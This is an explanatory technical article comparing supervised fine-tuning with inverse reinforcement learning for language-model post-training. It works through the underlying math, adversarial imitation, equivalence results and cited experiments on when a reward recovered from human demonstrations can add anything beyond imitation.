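# Can a reward recovered from human demonstrations improve a language model beyond supervised fine-tuning?

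## What do supervised fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning each do with human demonstrations?

A large language model learns first from a large body of general text and then, during post-training, from a smaller set of more carefully chosen data. Much of that data consists of demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a response for the model to learn from, usually written by a person and sometimes by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the demonstrated responses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same pairs to infer a reward under which the demonstrators' behaviour is near-optimal, then trains the model to generate responses that earn a high reward.

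SFT is simpler than IRL, takes less compute, and is a standard part of post-training. The case for trying IRL comes from tasks such as analytical writing and financial analysis. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) argues that these tasks have plenty of expert examples but no program that can check an answer. Both methods can learn from the same demonstrations. If IRL then produces a better model, the improvement has to come from how it uses them.

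### Copying the demonstrations

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision process: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends that token. From "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads with certainty to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" finishes the sentence. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

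$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Unlike an ordinary decision process, this one has no reward, so nothing in it marks one response as better than another.

SFT needs no reward. It minimises the supervised loss, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, averaged over the set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$:

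$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A demonstrated token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01, so training concentrates on the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model trained only on general text, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After fine-tuning, it answers that the capital is Paris.

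Researchers in robotics and driving knew supervised fine-tuning as behavioural cloning. The policy is trained to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own, so one early slip can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further slips are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues on how these errors accumulate. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the demonstrators' states, its expected errors over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If it learns the right action in the states it reaches itself, they grow only as $T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two expressions give 10 and 0.1.

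The comparison is a reason to train a model on its own outputs, but a limited one for language. The figures are worst cases, and they count any departure from the expert's action as a mistake, even though a prompt usually has many acceptable answers. The better figure also requires an expert to label whatever states the learner reaches, and a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't provide those labels.

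### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning reverses the arrangement. The policy generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. When the responses come from the current policy, this is on-policy training. For language models the usual objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

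The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed earlier version of the model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even when moving away would increase the reward.

For a given reward this objective has an exact solution, which Cai and colleagues derive:

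$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The derivation rewrites the objective for each prompt as $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ plus a constant. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies coincide, so the best choice is $\pi^*$ itself. The reward, then, reweights what the reference policy already does. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.2 above another gains a factor of about 7.4 in relative probability, but a response to which the reference policy gives no probability stays at zero whatever its score.

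Real training approaches this solution by small steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter on the algorithms, writes the basic update as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and it is weighted by $\Psi$, a measure of how good the action turned out to be. SFT follows the same kind of gradient, with $\Psi$ fixed at one and the actions taken from the demonstrations. It makes a bad response less likely only as a side effect of making a demonstrated one more likely. In reinforcement learning, $\Psi$ can be negative, so an update can directly lower the probability of actions the policy has just taken. $\Psi$ is also usually a score for the whole response, whereas the supervised loss is computed separately for each token.

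Many of the experiments on language models compute $\Psi$ by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of a separate value model. In the standard form, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, every token in the two successful responses has a weight of about +1.73, and every token in the other six has a weight of about −0.58.

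Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier scores answers by checking whether they are correct. Both methods require people to supply more than demonstrations.

### Inferring the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given observed, optimal behaviour, extract the reward that it optimises. For a small world with a list of states they found an exact test. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Jordan Alexander gives it as follows. Let the matrix $P_*$ hold the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes the expert's action, and $P_a$ the same probabilities for another action $a$.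 A list of rewards $R$, one for each state, qualifies only when, for every such $a$,

$$P_* V \ge P_a V, \qquad \text{where } V = R + \gamma P_* V$$

Here $V$ is the long-run value of each state for an agent that acts like the expert, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In every state, the expert's action must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added preferences for a wide gap between the best and second-best actions and for small reward values.

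When Ng and Russell had only a sample of the expert's behaviour, they fitted a reward that separated the expert from the policies found so far, solved for the best policy under that reward, added that policy to the set and repeated. They sought the reward because they considered it, more than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The hope of going beyond SFT comes from that claim. But the claim applies to the true reward, and a recovered reward has these advantages only to the extent that it is correct.

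*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even if the algorithm never recovers that function. The policy matches the expert's features, which are totals such as the miles of each type of road along a route.

Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and a method that assumes perfect behaviour handles them badly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption with a probability for every path $\zeta$, based on its features $f_\zeta$ and a set of reward weights $w$:

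$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)} \exp\!\big(w^\top f_\zeta\big)$$

The model assigns equal probability to equally rewarding paths, and a low but nonzero probability to poor ones. Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is the feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts that the model expects, so if drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, the weight on motorways rises. The formula for path probabilities has the same exponential form as the solution of the KL-penalised objective, which also weights each output by its probability under the reference policy.

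Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a baseline that picked the fastest route. The best of the other IRL models reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from inferring a reward at all, whichever method was used. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features that the researchers had chosen by hand, and nobody has a comparable list of features that make an essay good.

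Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and used its output as the policy's training signal. Their method alternates between one small update to the discriminator and one to the policy, which avoids the heavy computation of solving a full reinforcement learning problem after each change of reward. In theory, this minimises the difference between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions.

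Ho and Ermon compared the adversarial method with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using the same policy architecture for both. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, cloning never passed 60 per cent of expert performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert at every dataset size tested. On Reacher, another of the tasks, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method also used about as much simulated practice as training the expert on the true reward had. The humanoid results are a poor guide to how much a language model would gain, because all the networks started with random weights and a language model starts with a great deal of relevant skill.

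### One round of the adversarial loop

Suppose the demonstrations are poems that people wrote in answer to prompts. One round of training then runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts with their demonstrated poems, and the current policy generates poems of its own for the same prompts.

2. The discriminator $D_\phi$ receives both kinds and gives each a score between 0 and 1. An update to its weights $\phi$ raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's poems, by increasing

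$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log D_\phi(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\log\big(1 - D_\phi(x,y)\big)\big]$$

3. The score of each of the policy's poems, or some increasing function of it, becomes that poem's reward. A reinforcement learning step, for instance GRPO with a KL penalty, makes the poems that most resembled demonstrations more probable.

The next round begins with a slightly different policy, so the discriminator trains on new material. (Ho and Ermon label the two sides the other way round, with high scores for the policy's behaviour, and treat the score as a cost to reduce.)

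A perfect discriminator would score a response as the demonstrators' probability of producing it, divided by the sum of their probability and the policy's. Suppose 10 per cent of the human poems end with a moral and 30 per cent of the policy's do. Judged on that trait alone, a poem with a moral scores 0.25. Once the policy's rate has fallen to 10 per cent, poems with and without a moral both score 0.5, and the reward no longer pushes the policy to change that rate. The recovered reward therefore depends on the current policy as well as on the demonstrations.

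No update in the round directly raises the probability of a demonstrated poem. The demonstrations influence the policy only through the discriminator. Cai and colleagues' basic algorithm for language models follows this outline, but they derive it from the same likelihood that SFT maximises.

### Three meanings of "without a supervised loss"

A loop of this kind runs "without a supervised loss", but the phrase can describe three different things.

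It can mean that the model never went through an SFT stage on these demonstrations. Cai and colleagues, for example, put Qwen2.5 models straight into adversarial training. Those models were already instruction-tuned, meaning their developer had fine-tuned them on other examples. Success from this starting point shows that SFT on the new demonstrations is dispensable, but not that a model could do without SFT altogether.

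The phrase can also describe a model that is first trained with SFT on the demonstrations and then trained on the recovered reward alone. Ho and Ermon suggested a similar approach for control tasks, starting from a cloned policy to save practice time. SFT shapes the policy before reward training begins, and if the SFT model is also the reference policy, the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy towards it throughout that training.

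"Without a supervised loss" can also refer only to the objective used during reinforcement learning. That objective may include a supervised term, so that training maximises $J(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$ with weight $\lambda$. The phrase then means that $\lambda$ is zero, though the model may already have undergone SFT on the same data. Two papers can therefore both use the phrase accurately but test quite different training recipes.

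### What a fair comparison needs

SFT and IRL have to use the same demonstrations for an experiment to show that a gain comes from the recovered reward. Otherwise, the gain may come from better data alone.

A test of whether a recovered reward improves on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs both the SFT model and the starting model as baselines, because SFT does not always help. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems before SFT and 42.3 per cent after it. The 1.9-point drop is within the margin of error, but a method that left the starting model unchanged would still have scored higher than SFT.

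The token limit can also change which method scores higher, because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Cai and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 tokens for every method in their main comparisons. They also varied the limit on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four integers to make 24. The SFT model scored 40.7 per cent at every limit, while the model trained on the recovered reward scored 33.1 per cent with 256 tokens and 61.3 per cent with 4,096.

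Although the length limit was the same, the SFT model had learned from answers without working, so it had not been trained to use the space. A stricter test adds an SFT baseline whose demonstrations include working. Cai and colleagues ran this test, but the starting model wrote the working, so the baseline was limited by the quality of a weak model's explanations.

Computation is harder to equalise because SFT generates no responses during training, while the adversarial loop generates and scores new ones in every round. Cai and colleagues matched the number of generated responses across methods where they could, but they could not do this for SFT. A higher score for IRL can therefore show that the recovered reward improved the model, but not whether using the same amount of computation on more or better demonstrations would have improved it as much.

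## Can a reward recovered from demonstrations contain anything that supervised fine-tuning missed?

When SFT and IRL learn from the same demonstrations, the recovered reward can't contain information about the demonstrators that the demonstrations lack. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a dataset can't add information about its source. Fitting a reward and scoring the model's own responses with it are both processing steps, so by this argument IRL should do no better than SFT. For an idealised model, the two methods provably end at the same policy.

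### Why both methods can end at the same policy

For a fixed reward $r$, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. In IRL the reward is unknown, and the task is to find the one whose best policy, $\pi_r$, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Taking logarithms,

$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_r(x)$$

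A higher reward for response $y$ increases the second term wherever $y$ is the demonstrated response. It also increases $Z_r(x)$, which counts against every response to that prompt, and the increase is proportional to the probability that $\pi_r$ already gives $y$. If $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the frequency of each response among the demonstrations for a prompt, the two effects combine to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log \pi_r\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x) - \pi_r(y \mid x)\big]$$

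Fitting the reward to demonstrations raises the reward of any response that the policy gives less often than the demonstrators do, and lowers the reward of any that it gives more often. The fitting stops when the frequencies match, which is the same distribution at which SFT minimises its loss. Cai and colleagues derive the same difference, demonstrations minus policy outputs, for a neural network reward, and base their adversarial loop on it.

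Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(p_{\text{demo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus any constant shared by all responses to the prompt. A response has a positive reward if the demonstrators give it more often than the reference policy does. Li and Liu (2026) derive the same formula in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* by starting from SFT's target and finding the reward that would make it the best policy under a KL penalty.

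Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovered reward, fitted with β = 1 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Best policy, same rewards, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

With $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the reference probabilities by 0.4, 1 and 2.5, which reproduces the demonstrated frequencies. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the rewards the same squares those multipliers. After normalisation, the policy gives answer C 77 per cent of the time, although the demonstrators gave it only half the time. This effect, called sharpening, exaggerates the difference between the demonstrations and the reference policy but adds no new information about the answers.

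Sharpening can still help if C is correct and the other answers are demonstrators' mistakes, since accuracy rises from 50 to 77 per cent, but if the three answers are equally good poems, the policy has only become less varied. An SFT model can also be sharpened without further training. Sampling its three answers at a temperature of 0.5 gives C 66 per cent of the time, and always taking the most likely answer gives C every time. Researchers who sample both models at one fixed temperature may therefore attribute to the recovered reward a gain that a change of decoding would have produced.

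The formula also shows that IRL is at a disadvantage with rare responses. A rare response becomes more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. For a response 1,000 times rarer, the difference must exceed $6.9\beta$. In practice, the policy must also generate the response before a reward can reinforce it, whereas SFT can train on a demonstration that the model would almost never have written. Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Training near the reference policy mostly changes probabilities within that set, whether the signal comes from demonstrations or rewards.

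### SFT as a form of inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a closer connection, token by token. They start from inverse soft-Q-learning, an IRL method that replaces the separate reward and policy with one function, $Q(s,a)$. This is the long-run value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$, including a bonus for keeping the policy random. From $Q$ come the value of a piece of text and the policy:

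$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \log \pi_Q(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The reward for a token is what remains of $Q$ after subtracting the value of the text that the token leads to, $r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Inverse soft-Q-learning looks for the $Q$ that makes the total reward of the demonstrations high relative to the value of their starting points:

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0)\Big]$$

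Written out for a response of three tokens, the expression in brackets is

$$Q_0 - V_1 + Q_1 - V_2 + Q_2 - V_3 - V_0 = (Q_0 - V_0) + (Q_1 - V_1) + (Q_2 - V_2) - V_3$$

The text is complete after the third token, so $V_3$ is zero. Each remaining bracket is the log-probability of a demonstrated token, and SFT maximises their sum.

The regrouping depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is no discount, so a later token counts as much as an earlier one. With a discount $\gamma$ below one, the values would enter as $\gamma V_1$ and $\gamma V_2$ and would not cancel fully. The second is what Li and colleagues call a "linear conjugate", which means the objective adds no extra penalty on the rewards. Such a penalty would transform each reward term nonlinearly before the sum, and the values would no longer cancel. Inverse soft-Q-learning with a discount or a reward penalty is a different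 method from SFT and can give a different policy.

The same algebra gives a reward for every token in an SFT model:

$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The values at the end add up to a constant for each prompt, so they don't affect which policy is best. An SFT model's log-probabilities therefore already work as a recovered reward. But the best policy for that reward, with the same bonus for randomness, is the SFT model itself. Li and colleagues then improved SFT models by training them with a reward of this type, and the equivalence alone can't explain that gain.

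Their suggested explanation is that the reward may be more accurate than the policy. They prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy's behaviour, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the objective penalises large rewards. But the equivalence with SFT doesn't require this penalty, and as $\mu$ approaches zero the bound allows arbitrarily large errors. The bound therefore gives little assurance about a reward read from an ordinary SFT model.

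Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, also describe SFT as reinforcement learning, but their argument recovers no reward. They fix one in advance: $r(y)$ is 1 if the policy's response $y$ matches the demonstration $y^*$ exactly, and 0 otherwise. They then rewrite the SFT update as an average over the policy's own responses, each with a weight $w(y)$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

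The identity is correct. If the policy gives the demonstration a probability of 0.001, one in 1,000 samples would match it on average, and the weight of 1,000 makes up for that. Gan and colleagues conclude that SFT gives no credit to good alternatives, which is true of any single update. They also conclude that the weight makes SFT's gradients explode, which goes too far. SFT computes its gradient directly from the demonstration instead of relying on a sample to match it, and the gradient with respect to the score the model gives each token always lies between −1 and 1.

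Swamy and colleagues prove another equivalence, this time for a method that does use the model's own outputs. SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses. In a version with a linear loss, the term from the model's responses averages exactly zero, because pushing down every response in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing. Only the SFT update remains. The result doesn't cover the usual version, which has a curved loss, but it shows that contrasting demonstrations with on-policy samples doesn't guarantee a different outcome from SFT.

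All these results assume the model can reach the optimum of its objective. A real model has limited data and capacity, and sometimes can't compute the likelihood it's supposed to maximise.

### When judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues worked mainly with preference data, meaning people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers can fit a policy to those choices directly, or first fit a reward model and then use it for on-policy training. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. In experiments, however, fitting a reward model first usually produces a better policy.

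One explanation is that many tasks have a generation–verification gap, meaning that a simple rule can recognise a good response but producing one is complicated. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model may learn the rule from data that would not be enough to determine the policy. The reward adds no information to the demonstrations, but it narrows reinforcement learning's search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

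To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first ran SFT on 117,000 examples, then used about 93,000 preference pairs in two ways. In the offline method, they trained the policy directly on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the online method, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on the best and worst. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings, and GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

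The online method performed better at every model size. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the preference data. It also improved models already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. The policy generated its summaries in a single batch, so the advantage didn't depend on updating the samples throughout training.

Several simpler explanations don't account for the benefit of online training. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, so the benefit didn't come from extra updates. Adding more posts for the policy to summarise nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate, so sample quantity wasn't the cause. The researchers also replaced the human preferences with GPT-4o's choices between the SFT model's own summaries, which removed the advantage of a reward model trained on varied data.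 Online training still improved the offline DPO model.

Two results support the simple-judge explanation more directly. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Online training also gained little or nothing when the researchers removed the gap in difficulty between judging and generating. For two-word summaries, where the policy has little to plan, it added only about 1 per cent to the win rate. For a reward based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary, it added nothing, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

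The two-word result is fairly persuasive. GPT-4o supplied the preferences both in that test and in the earlier one where online training helped, so the source of the labels probably doesn't explain the result. The ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. To score a summary of a new post, the reward model would need the human summary of that post, which it doesn't have. Any theory in which progress depends on an accurate reward would predict the same failure.

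Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also found that online and semi-online training did much better than offline methods on mathematics and instruction following. Online and semi-online training performed about equally well, with either DPO or GRPO. These results strengthen the case that on-policy training helps when a useful reward exists, but they do not show whether demonstrations alone can provide one.

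Unlike a preference pair, a demonstration doesn't include a worse response, so the discriminator has to compare it with whatever the policy currently writes. The easiest difference to learn may have little to do with quality. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) restates a theoretical result about experts who solve a task in different ways. With $n$ examples, the shortfall of a policy trained to imitate them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the error of a trained verifier shrinks as $H/n$, where $H$ is the task length. A hundred times more data therefore cuts the first by at most a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. But this verifier learns from rewards attached to the experts' data, which plain demonstrations also lack.

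Language models do seem able to recognise better open-ended writing than they usually produce. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compared a single piece of creative writing by a model with the piece that the same model picked out of $N$ attempts. The chosen pieces were better, and the difference grew with $N$ and was larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B at every $N$. This comparison doesn't show whether demonstrations can direct that ability towards what the demonstrators valued.

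Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of the explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. Swamy and colleagues had found that an implicit reward model, which is built from a policy's token probabilities, ranks held-out responses less accurately than a separate reward model. They reasoned that the implicit model has to learn the harder task of generation. Razin and colleagues trained both types of model on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new graphs, the implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 per cent for the separate model, but it generated no valid routes.

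They also prove that a reward implicit in a policy can be good at judging answers even if the policy is bad at generating them. An implicit model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of generating a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. A margin of $2.3\beta$ limits the rise to about tenfold, so a model that found a correct answer once in a billion attempts might still find one only once in a hundred million. This weakens one argument for a separate reward model, but it doesn't refute the idea that a simple judge narrows the search for a policy.

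### Learning from the model's own mistakes

An older argument for on-policy training is that a cloned policy's errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the source of the $T^2\epsilon$ comparison, cites an example in which a policy predicts a sequence where each output depends on the one before. During training, the policy is given the correct previous output. If its error rate in training is one in 1,000, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps when the policy uses its own previous output, compared with 0.1 when it is given the correct one.

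Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act while the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action. The learner retrains with those labels added to its data, and the cycle repeats. This bounds the extra loss at about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. $u$ is small if the expert can recover quickly, but it can be as large as $T$ if one mistake ruins everything that follows, in which case the advantage over imitation disappears.

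IRL uses a reward inferred from finished demonstrations because it has no expert to label a language model's half-finished drafts. That reward may be wrong about flawed drafts, where guidance matters most. Swamy and colleagues add that a model can only append tokens, so it can't delete a mistake. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can notice a wrong step and correct it before giving its answer.

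Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether the errors need to multiply at all. The older analysis bounds the average error per step and then charges each error with the loss of all later reward. Foster and colleagues instead measure how far the policy's whole sequences differ from the expert's, which is what the log-probability loss in SFT controls. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a policy that uses one set of weights at every step, the two bounds on lost reward are roughly

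$$\text{older: } \frac{RH\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{newer: } \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible total reward, $H$ the length of the sequence, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. If each response earns at most 1, for a correct final answer, then lengthening responses from 100 to 1,000 tokens makes the older bound ten times worse and leaves the newer one unchanged. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even a learner that can query the expert does no better than plain imitation. IRL can't query the expert, so it has even less information than that learner.

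Human writers don't always give the same response to a prompt, and the results are less favourable for experts whose responses vary. If reward can accumulate at every step, the loss from imitation may grow with the square of the length of the task, unless mistakes are recoverable. Querying the expert still brings no general advantage. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, performance didn't deteriorate with length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. A simplified text-generation test gave largely the same result, though less clearly.

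These guarantees require the expert's policy to be among those the model can represent. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls this assumption impractical, and it clearly is for a small model copying expert writers. In a constructed example where the assumption fails, half the demonstrations are "aa" and half are "bb", but the policy can't take its first letter into account when choosing its second. SFT gives each letter a probability of 0.5 in both positions, so half of the policy's outputs are "ab" or "ba", which no demonstrator wrote. On-policy training with a reward that rules those out would lead the policy to always write "aa" or always write "bb".

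SFT and reward training measure distance in opposite directions. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy, which heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the demonstrators did. Swamy and colleagues show that training on a reward, with a bonus for randomness, minimises the divergence from the policy to the reward's ideal distribution, which penalises the policy for producing responses that are very unlikely under that distribution. The direction matters only when the policy can't match the ideal distribution exactly. In that case, reward training may give more reliable but less varied responses, even though it has no extra information about the demonstrators.

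This is a real opportunity for IRL, but IRL also needs a favourable assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* looks for a policy that does well under every reward in a chosen set, and assumes that the set contains the true reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise counts an IRL problem as well specified if the expert's behaviour is the best policy under some reward in the set. For essays or financial analysis, nobody can check that the set contains such a reward.

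No theorem guarantees a large improvement in the worst case. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, when the model can't represent the expert, the error of next-token prediction can grow in proportion to the length of the text. According to the paper, there is "little hope" of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better on every problem. Whether interactive methods could avoid this limit is an open question.

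### Reasoning that the demonstrations leave out

Many demonstrations give only an answer, while the model writes a reasoning trace before answering. The probability that matters is then the probability of reaching the demonstrated answer $a$ to a question $q$ by any trace $z$:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(a, z \mid q)$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible traces of 100 tokens each. The exact likelihood sums over all possible traces, so Cai and colleagues treat it and its gradient as impractical to compute. Standard SFT on question–answer pairs avoids this sum by training the model to answer immediately, so it doesn't teach the model which traces lead to the answer.

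Training with a reward can avoid the sum over reasoning traces and still improve the reasoning. In Cai and colleagues' method, the reward depends only on the question and the answer, but each update also changes the probability of the trace that led to the answer. Suppose one trace in 100 leads to an expert-quality answer. If the discriminator scores that answer highly, training makes that trace more likely, even though the demonstrations contained no reasoning.

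SFT most clearly leaves information in the demonstrations unused when the model reasons before it answers. IRL still aims to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, so its objective remains equivalent to maximum likelihood, but ordinary SFT no longer optimises that likelihood.

The derivation doesn't fully apply to training. It assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward, whereas the algorithm uses whatever policy it has reached. Cai and colleagues also define the reward as the discriminator's probability that an answer came from an expert, which must lie between 0 and 1. In the example of the three answers, matching the demonstrations with $\beta = 1$ required rewards 1.83 apart, which is impossible within that range, although a smaller $\beta$ would solve the problem there. Their final method departs further from the likelihood argument because its discriminator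 compares two answers and can rate them as tied.

Hidden reasoning can also be trained without a discriminator. Cai and colleagues mention methods that let the model write a trace and then reward the model according to the probability it gives the expert's answer. These methods work most naturally when the answer is short. A poem has so many acceptable versions that the probability of one particular text is weak evidence of whether the preceding reasoning was good. A discriminator can reward a poem that differs from the expert's, so its advantage over these methods should be greatest where answers are long and varied.

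### What the discriminator already knows

The data-processing inequality applies to information that comes from the demonstrations, but a discriminator usually starts as a pretrained language model, which may already represent whether an argument is coherent or the steps of a calculation follow. It then only has to learn from the demonstrations which of those qualities matter. A few hundred examples could be enough, even if they were far too few to teach the qualities themselves.

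SFT normally starts from a pretrained model too, so this knowledge gives IRL an advantage only if a discriminator makes better use of it. Razin and colleagues give a reason it might. A separate reward model applies one linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole response, so responses with similar meanings tend to get similar scores. An implicit reward model depends more on the particular tokens, so raising its reward for one response can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

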